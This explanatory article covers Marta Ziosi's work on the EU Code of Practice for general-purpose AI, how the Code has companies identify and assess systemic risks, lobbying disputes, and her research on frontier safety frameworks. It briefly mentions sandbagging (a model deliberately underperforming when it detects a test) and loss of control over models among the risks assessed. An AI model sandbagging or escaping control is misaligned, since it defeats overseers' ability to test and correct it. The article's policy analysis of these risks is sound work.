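# Marta Ziosi on systemic risk assessment and the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

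## Who is Marta Ziosi, and how was the Code of Practice drafted?

Marta Ziosi is an Italian AI policy researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. From September 2024 to July 2025 she was a vice-chair of one of the four working groups that prepared the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Her group dealt with how companies should find and assess large-scale risks from their most advanced models. Her papers, most of which have several co-authors, examine company safety policies and international standards in relation to the same problem. Before that she worked on algorithmic bias and on liability for harm that AI causes.

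### Career

Ziosi has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and philosophy from University College Maastricht and a master's in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Marta Ziosi* profile. Her doctoral research at the Oxford Internet Institute was on algorithmic bias and AI policy. She has also worked for the think tank The Future Society, research centres at Harvard and in Montreal, and DG CNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. She is now Lead of AI Best Practices and researches standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which could pose severe risks to public safety.

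She also founded AI for People, a non-profit association. Announcing its first workshop, Ziosi (2020) wrote that technology should serve people, and that this required narrowing the gap "in knowledge, in action and in tools for change" between civil society and technical experts. The free online workshop ran for two days in August 2020. Seven speakers covered topics from hands-on programming to the cultural meaning of AI, and Ziosi taught the introduction to AI ethics. The association then organised a conference, first held in 2021 with sponsorship from EurAI, the European AI association (*AI for People Conference (AI4P)*). AI for People was small and run by volunteers. Its donation page shows €2,992.61 raised towards a goal of €3,000 for expenses such as accountant's fees and bank charges.

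### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered particular uses of AI, banning some and regulating others as high-risk. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. The legal wording on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. All providers of these models have duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk.

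"Systemic risk" here means a risk that meets three conditions, under the definition reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. First, it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses and people downstream.

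On a strict reading, the first of these conditions excludes AI harms that are serious and widespread but not specific to the frontier. For example, a crude hiring program can discriminate against thousands of applicants. On a looser reading, the mention of fundamental rights brings such harms back into the definition, at least where more capable models make them worse. The Code's drafters had to work with that ambiguity, and lobbyists made use of it.

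Capabilities are hard to define in law, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the figure. In a joint statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the people who drafted that chapter of the Code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. The threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, make contesting the presumption quick and reliable, and look into thresholds that take account of capabilities. If the estimates are right and nothing changes, duties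 written for about a dozen large developers will apply to many others.

### What a provider gains by signing

The duties bind every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. Signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code, which will mean less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other methods, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission has also said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means" and may get more requests for information.

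These are real incentives, but they do not amount to a safe harbour. A company that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then recognised) is legally presumed to comply with the law. Following the Code only counts as evidence of compliance, and the regulator still judges each case. Under the Act, codes are a stopgap until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists, and the Commission had not yet requested one when the Code came out.

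On 1 August 2025, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and the AI Board, where the member states sit, published their assessments that the Code was adequate. The duties applied from the next day, but SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives enforcement dates of 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta is not on the list. Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (2025) reported that Meta's global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had announced in February 2025 that the company would not sign.

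### How the experts drafted it

The drafting method was unusual for the EU. Companies and their associations write the codes of conduct that exist under EU data protection and platform law, and European standards bodies work by consensus. For this Code, the AI Office chose thirteen unpaid independent experts to write the text. They had to hear everyone's views but could include a rule without anyone's agreement.

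The experts led four working groups. Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, group 3 covered technical measures to reduce systemic risk, and group 4 covered the internal governance of companies. Ziosi's group, group 2, was called "Risk identification and assessment, including evaluations". Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The group's chair was Matthias Samwald, an associate professor at the Medical University of Vienna who works on AI in science and medicine. Ziosi was vice-chair with Alexander Zacherl, a systems designer who had worked at DeepMind and helped build the technical team of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The September 2024 announcement, reposted with the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place*, lists both vice-chairs, as does the final text.

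| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office invites participants and opens a consultation, which draws 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Online kick-off with nearly 1,000 attendees |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, now in separate documents |
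| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code, in three chapters |

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, participants could comment on each draft in working group meetings or in writing within about two weeks, and providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The chairs briefed the member states and the European Parliament as well. Mateus Carvalho, who is researching the process, requested the documents through the website AsktheEU. According to the correspondence, the first draft received roughly 354 feedback forms. The second received about 229 general forms and another 150 for working group 2 alone, and the third received 158 and 107. Ziosi's group therefore had a few hundred submissions to read in about three months, in addition to the comments made in meetings. An official in the AI Office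 told Kroet that the May deadline slipped because participants had asked for more time to comment.

Over these months the original division of labour partly broke down. By the second draft the chairs had merged everything on systemic risk into one section, which became the Safety and Security chapter and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of groups 2, 3 and 4 jointly put their names on its title page (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, from all four groups, likewise put their names jointly to the first draft. The AI Office gave legal advice throughout. Each chair signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them until 10 July 2030 from disclosing details of the drafting without the Office's written approval.

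Public records therefore do not show which passages Ziosi wrote. Given her group's remit, she was probably most involved in the parts on identifying and assessing risk, but this is an inference from the organisation chart. It is safer to credit the chapter to the chairs jointly.

### The dispute over access

The most persistent complaint about the process was that the companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, made this case from insider interviews and lobby papers. Nearly half of the companies on the reported list of invitees to the provider workshops were American. The roughly 350 other organisations were limited to working group meetings and plenaries. Participants submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on each other's, and the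 AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Ziosi had founded AI for People to narrow a similar gap between civil society and technical experts.

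The Commission replied that all participants "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with its own announcements. In *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the Commission called the workshops crucial because they let providers talk directly with the chairs and vice-chairs. It also promised all participants high-level minutes, which the campaigners' sources said never came.

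The Act itself contained a better defence of the unequal access. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and other experts may "support the process". Only providers carry the duties and can sign the code, and they know their models best. The chairs were also free to meet any other stakeholder who asked. Access was still unequal, but the inequality had a legal basis. The companies felt outnumbered, and Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. The headcount supports this, since CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts industry as a whole at 21 percent of participants.

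It is harder to establish whether the access changed the text. The campaigners' best evidence concerns the list of risks that every signatory must assess, which Ziosi's group handled. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the mandatory list to the optional one, and in the third draft it did. The sequence may suggest that the lobbying worked, and the identical wording looks like coordination. But the companies also had a statutory argument, that discrimination is not obviously specific to the most advanced models, and the chairs could have accepted it on its merits from anyone. The lobby papers and successive drafts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

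Reporters Without Borders left the process after the third draft. According to Eunews, its director general complained that the text had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the closing phase as well. In a later academic critique, *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) go further, arguing that the Code turns large technology companies from objects of regulation into its co-producers. They base this on a close reading of the Code, the Act and an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines, which is much better evidence of how the Code divides responsibility than of who persuaded whom.

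A second complaint concerned the consultants who supported the AI Office. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two campaign groups were taking it to the European Ombudsman. One contractor, Wavestone, had received a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in 2024, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written submissions. This work was modest but not trivial, since there were hundreds of submissions and a few weeks between drafts. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, thought such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

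More may eventually emerge from the files Carvalho has requested. They include the feedback forms, the consultants' reports and five sets of workshop minutes, so someone did write minutes. In February 2026 the Commission asked him to narrow the request to 15 documents. He objected that this was too few for research, and the Commission has since sent him several batches of attachments.

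## How does the Code tell companies to identify and assess systemic risks?

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for providers of the most advanced models. Three of them make up the risk assessment, in which the company identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, analyses each one, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. These steps match the remit of Ziosi's working group. The company has to describe its approach in advance in a "Safety and Security Framework", and it later reports the results for each model to the AI Office.

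A company must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. It repeats the assessment if, for example, the model gains new tools or a serious incident undermines the earlier result. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a set amount of training compute. Cyber offence, the risk that a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, is a useful example for explaining the steps.

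### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, however unlikely the company thinks they are. The first is cyber offence. The second is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, meaning that a model makes such attacks or accidents easier or worse. The third is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, meaning that a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

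The company also has to look for risks beyond these four. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples that includes major accidents, loss of privacy, discrimination, environmental damage, the concentration of power and harm to non-human welfare. It must also consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office.

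Companies then filter the risks they have identified, keeping only those that meet all three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk, including being specific to high-impact capabilities. They also consider six other characteristics, including how fast the harm could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities. This filter applies to discrimination but not to cyber offence.

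For each risk that remains, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. For cyber offence, one might involve a criminal gang with modest skills that uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write code to exploit it. Another might involve a state's hackers, who already have the skills but could now attack many more targets at once. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate". The third draft was stricter and required each scenario to spell out the pathway to harm and the sources of the risk.

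### Analysing a risk

The analysis begins with information that does not depend on the particular model. For the hospital scenario, the company could search incident databases, interview security experts and check what competitors' models can already do.

The company must then run model evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the chapter's glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Testers have to get as much out of the model as the people in the scenario could, so they need comparable tools and computing power. They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since a model's refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether it could write one. They must guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. The company might set the model hacking tasks, or run an "uplift study" that compares what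 novices achieve with and without it. For most risks and methods, the drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for this work.

Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures for reducing systemic risk. Depending on the area of risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, assuming the law required them and competent regulators oversaw them.

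The Code comes close to what those experts wanted, but it allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". That can be any model released before the chapter was published, provided the company knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can also go ahead without outside testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it means a model can reach the market without an outside test.

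Once it has the evaluation results, the company models the risk by tracing the pathway from the model to the harm. In the hospital example, the steps might be that the gang finds the flaw, writes a working attack and gets in before anyone has patched the software. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express this as a range of percentages multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate". Under the third draft, companies would have had to quantify where possible and, for the four mandatory risks, make their best effort to use quantitative indicators. The final wording may reflect the state of the science more accurately, but it makes different companies' estimates difficult to compare.

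The analysis continues after release. Suggested methods for spotting misuse include monitoring known malware, code repositories and public forums. The company must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than a safe reference model. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. If the company learns that the model played a part in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send a first report to the AI Office within five days.

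### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The last step is known as risk evaluation in risk management standards. The second draft also used that term, but the final text uses "acceptance determination", which readers are unlikely to confuse with a model evaluation.

For each of the four mandatory risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers that refer to what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must explain why its tiers or criteria keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or users getting round safeguards. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

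The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included a sample tier for cyber offence, only to illustrate the structure. The final chapter has no sample tier. In the draft's example, a model would reach the unacceptable tier if it could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before a model reached that point, the company would need to secure it to a level that, according to the example, did not yet exist.

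This is a high bar, and the gang in the hospital scenario could do a lot of damage with a model that falls well short of it. A company could add lower tiers for such cases, but that is largely its own choice. The second draft included a request for tiers on a scale comparable across companies where possible, but the third draft omitted it to give companies more flexibility.

If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat risk identification, analysis and acceptance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. The overall risk must also be acceptable. The company makes these decisions itself, but it must give the AI Office its detailed reasoning, all the relevant evaluation results, and at least five random samples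 of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

### How the list of risks changed

The mandatory list shrank from six risks to four during drafting. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed automated AI research as a separate risk. In the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs merged it into loss of human oversight, which they later renamed loss of control. The third draft removed discrimination from the mandatory list.

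| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Status of discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale, harmful manipulation; large-scale, illegal discrimination | Mandatory, but excluding intentional misuse |
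| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a separate list "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example companies must draw on when looking for further risks |

The drafters gave two reasons for the change in the third draft. They had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had left out. They named the rest of the AI Act, data protection law, and the EU's platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Discrimination was open to exclusion for the first reason because the second draft had described it as coming from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, whereas the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to capabilities.

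In CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gave a strong reply to the claim that other laws would fill the gap. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and a system built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk. If it does, its maker has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. That duty may not cover a bias in the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

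CDT also disputed the first reason, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This is a good reason not to expect discrimination to disappear as models improve. It is weaker evidence that discrimination meets the legal test, because a risk can grow with capabilities without being specific to the most capable models. If smaller models have a milder form of the same prejudice, a company can argue that the risk fails the test.

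### The lawmakers' objection

In March 2025, eight of the AI Act's negotiators wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency of the Council. Seven of the eight were current or former members of Parliament, from four party groups ranging from the centre-right to the Greens.

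Their main argument was that the drafters had confused which models the systemic-risk rules cover with which risks providers must assess. Capabilities and reach determine which models are covered, but they argued that the provider of a covered model must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. They had never agreed to make this voluntary, and they did not think a code of practice could narrow a law that Parliament and Council had passed. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the draft would be a poor model for future standards because it included fundamental rights only for information.

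The negotiators can speak reliably about what they intended, but the definition they passed only partly supports them. It requires the risk itself to be specific to high-impact capabilities, as the drafters had noted in their defense. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports the lawmakers better because it includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. The AI Office had anticipated part of the problem. In a note in the second draft, it pointed out that the definition of systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code, and that the list of risks might therefore belong in official guidelines.

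The final text partly met the lawmakers' demands. Under the third draft, companies had to consider other risks only where they could reasonably foresee them. Under the final text, every company must compile a list that draws on fundamental rights and describe to the AI Office how it did so. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk. But a company can still list discrimination and conclude that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, in which case these steps do not require it to write scenarios, run tests or bring in outside evaluators for that risk. CDT had complained that external assessors would examine only the risks that a company had identified, and the final chapter does not require them to look for omissions.

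In their joint statement, on the Future of Life Institute page, the chairs describe the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the Act's definition and ask the Commission to state that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. The lawmakers had attacked this narrow reading. The statement does not mention discrimination or fundamental rights. Ziosi, whose doctoral research was on algorithmic bias, signed it with the other chairs, but one cannot tell from a joint statement what any of them would have preferred.

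### Is there enough evidence for the risks on the list?

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets, had almost the opposite worry about the mandatory list. In *EU AI Act* (2024), its response to the first draft, it argued that several of the six risks lacked evidence. It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model" and considered CBRN risks remote on the evidence of the time. It also argued that manipulation depended too much on context to measure by testing a model alone, and that automated AI research was not in itself a risk. Hugging Face found cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted that model-level tests could capture them.

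Hugging Face thought the most likely source of large-scale harm was companies using immature AI in the wrong places, and that the draft had almost entirely missed this. Its examples included faulty AI-written code causing a worldwide outage and a model misjudging people's entitlement to benefits. It suspected that the draft's list of risks followed the priorities of the largest developers, whose own safety policies already covered the same topics. Hugging Face also had an interest here, since it speaks for smaller and open-source developers who would struggle with the cost of complying, but its objection could still be right.

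The later drafts addressed some of these points. They no longer list automated AI research separately, they define loss of control, and they require companies to consider major accidents and risks to critical sectors when looking for further risks. The chairs responded to the complaint about evidence by including the precautionary principle in the chapter's recitals rather than by providing more evidence. Under this principle, companies cannot dismiss a risk merely because the data are incomplete. This is reasonable for harms that would be catastrophic or irreversible, but it makes the different treatment of discrimination harder to defend, because Hugging Face thought the evidence for that risk was better. The different treatment therefore has to be justified by the legal definition.

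The list is selective compared with a literature review published eight days after the first draft. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) screened 1,781 documents, analysed 86 of them, and found 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. Ziosi is not an author of this review or of the survey of 76 experts, though Lucia Velasco, who co-wrote the review, was at the same Oxford institute.

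Three of the Code's mandatory risks closely match the review's categories of control, security and warfare. Manipulation, another mandatory risk, overlaps with the categories of democracy and information. The review also has categories for discrimination, fundamental rights, the economy, the environment, power and harms to non-humans, but the Code includes these only among the types and examples that companies consider when they look for further risks. The review's category for failures of governance has no real equivalent in the Code.

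The comparison shows that the drafters chose a small part of a much wider field. Whether companies consider most of the rest depends on how seriously each one searches for risks itself. The comparison does not show that the Code's list is too short, because Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics had written about and deliberately did not judge how plausible any of it was. For the same reason, the inclusion of loss of control in their review cannot be used to answer Hugging Face.

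### Applying the chapter

The Commission can now enforce the rules against new models, and much of the scrutiny falls to the AI Office because outsiders see fewer of the documents. Signatories send the Office their frameworks and model reports, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise, and normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code's second draft had made publication, with redactions, the normal practice.

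The chairs doubted that the Office had enough staff for this. They backed a proposal, in the statement on the Future of Life Institute page, to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier, and asked for a separate foresight unit to do so. They also wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027, when the Commission could reconsider the list of four systemic risks.

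## What does her research find missing from current AI risk assessment?

The Code requires companies to justify their own risk tiers, and two papers Ziosi led help explain why this is hard. Companies put most of their effort into testing what a model can do, and they rarely show how the results bear on the likelihood or severity of harm.

The earlier paper, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), is a research memo that compares companies' frontier safety frameworks with international standards. These frameworks are policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The memo covers those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, chosen because they are among the most established. The main standards are ISO 31000, which covers risk management in any organisation; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI; and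 ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety.

The memo is a close reading of published documents. Its 23 authors acknowledge several times that companies may do more internally than they disclose.

### Where the frameworks fall short

Under the standards, an organisation identifies risks by looking for their sources, the events they could cause and the people those events could affect, and it notes where its own knowledge is weak. The five companies mostly start from a preset list of risks, such as CBRN and cyber offence. OpenAI and Meta at least give criteria for inclusion. OpenAI considers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The measurability criterion may exclude serious risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. Meta also holds workshops with outside experts to look for emerging risks. Several companies mention red-teaming, in which testers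 attack a model to expose its weaknesses, but they also use it to test safeguards and seldom explain how it would reveal a risk that isn't on the list.

Companies also seldom justify their thresholds. Under the standards, an organisation decides in advance how it will measure a risk's likelihood and consequences and how much risk it will accept. The companies instead set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they must add safeguards. Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations, but it was an analogy. The company had loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a given level for one risk, such as CBRN, represented as much danger as the same level for another, such as automated AI research.

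The largest gap is in risk analysis. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. To turn that score into a risk estimate, a company must judge who would use the model for attacks, how often they would try, how much more often they would succeed with its help, and what damage they would do. The frameworks leave most of these judgments implicit. Companies that use several methods rarely explain how they combine the results.

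Comparisons between models raise a similar problem. ISO 14971, the medical devices standard, lets a manufacturer reuse a similar device's risk analysis only after systematically assessing how the differences between the devices could lead to hazards. Meta and Anthropic also compare their models with others to decide what to test, but according to the memo, it is unclear whether they make such an assessment. The Code's exemption for models no riskier than a "safe reference model" depends on the same kind of comparison.

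Under Guide 51, the decision stage should include judging the risk both before and after safeguards are in place. Microsoft does this, but few of the other companies do so explicitly. Companies often send the decision to senior managers without describing what information the managers see or how they compare it with the thresholds.

### What the companies do better

The standards supply the missing structure, but they are abstract and were written with narrower AI systems in mind. They also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which co-publishes some of them, does so every three to twelve years.

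Companies have added several useful practices. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds them, which saves effort when there are many risks to cover. Guide 51 has a detailed section on risk analysis but no such trigger. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing, which standards rarely mention. Anthropic and Microsoft have channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover. Google tests models with extra tools attached because its customers will use the models that way.

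Capability thresholds also let a company act before anyone agrees on a probability. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding was enough to require stronger safeguards. The memo recommends keeping such mechanisms and adding the reasoning about risk used in the standards.

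### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation offers a complete example of that reasoning. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to fewer than one per billion flight hours. One aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 274,000 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can test a single aircraft for that long. But 10,000 aircraft flying at that rate would take about 27 years, so people can eventually use accident records to check whether the industry is near the limit.

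Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This threshold describes what a model can do, whereas the aviation limit describes how often something may go wrong. To compare them, one would need a unit of exposure to replace the flight hour, such as a year of public access to the model, and the probability of an attack over that period, a definition of "catastrophic", and the highest probability the company would accept.

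The threshold alone isn't enough because risk also depends on how many groups attempt such an attack. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 groups try each year, and access to the model, with its safeguards, raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model then adds 0.009 expected attacks a year, or about one every 111 years. If only ten groups try, it adds about one every 1,111 years. The model is on the same side of the threshold in both cases because its abilities are identical, but the risk differs by a factor of ten.

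Anthropic's policy does address likelihood in its discussion of safeguards, where it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. But it does not quantify "significantly" or the initial likelihood.

A more precise capability threshold would not solve this. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a numerical test of whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The test measures speed rather than harm, a difference that mattered in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator with access to non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's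 early-warning threshold by then.

### The open problems

The later paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), turns gaps like these into a research agenda. It reviews the literature on five stages of risk management: planning (setting the purpose, context and criteria), identification, analysis, evaluation (deciding whether a risk is acceptable) and mitigation.

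The paper sorts the problems into three kinds. Some persist because there is no scientific or technical consensus. Others arise because frontier AI, or the way companies manage it, conflicts with established risk management. In the rest, people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly. The distinction is useful because more research may resolve a scientific disagreement but is unlikely to make a company apply a method it already has. The paper also lists who should work on each problem, as in these three examples.

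| Stage | Problem | Kind | Who should work on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | Looking beyond a model's capabilities and tendencies to how people deploy and interact with it | Poor implementation | Developers' safety teams, outside evaluators, researchers, regulators |
| Estimating severity and likelihood | Making risk models comprehensive when risks interact and historical data are scarce | No scientific consensus | Developers' safety and risk modelling teams, researchers, experts in fields such as biosecurity |
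| Risk acceptance | Judging a model's combined risk when some risks are harder to measure than others | Conflict with established risk management | Developers' safety and policy teams, researchers, experts in the relevant fields, standards bodies |

The identification problem arises because the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on what tools it has and who can access it. The Code and US government guidance already list such factors among the sources of risk, but company frameworks still focus on capabilities and, to a lesser extent, tendencies such as sandbagging.

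The paper illustrates estimation with the example of a criminal group that attacks small businesses with ransomware. AI could help the group collect email addresses, write the malware and draft convincing phishing messages. In a method the paper attributes to Murray and colleagues, analysts break such an attack into steps and estimate what would happen at each step without AI. They then use benchmark results to estimate how AI changes each step, and combine the figures into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied the method to nine cybersecurity risk models. It is close to the link that the memo found missing, but loss of control has no comparable history to use as a baseline. Analysts would have to rely on expert judgement, and the paper treats the proper use and limits of such judgement as largely unexplored.

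The acceptance problem arises when a company has judged each risk separately and must then decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. One established method weights the risks and adds them up, and another lets a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether these methods work for frontier AI, where the harms include deaths, financial losses and violations of rights. They also leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. The Code already requires signatories to judge overall risk, although there is no agreed method for doing so.

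The paper doesn't list regulators among those who should solve this last problem, although it points out that in aviation the regulator sets the acceptable accident rate. It does list them for the related problem of getting companies to apply their criteria consistently. Developers appear in all three rows of the table, and the lists don't show who should lead or pay.

The paper proposes no solutions because its authors think people closer to each problem are better placed to find them. According to a note, the listed authors do not necessarily endorse every part. The list of problems is not meant to be exhaustive, and a topic may have few entries because researchers understand it poorly. The paper is therefore better evidence that a question is open than that any particular group should answer it.

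### Do the standards fit general-purpose models?

Risk management standards normally begin with what a product is for and where people will use it, but a general-purpose model has no fixed context of use. The same model may write school essays, run inside hospital software and help its developer build the next model. This is a serious objection to borrowing from aviation, where engineers know roughly what an aircraft will do. Ziosi and colleagues accept in the memo that it is uncertain how companies should define context for such models. They suggest that companies start with their internal uses, which they know well, and learn about outside uses through contracts and monitoring after release.

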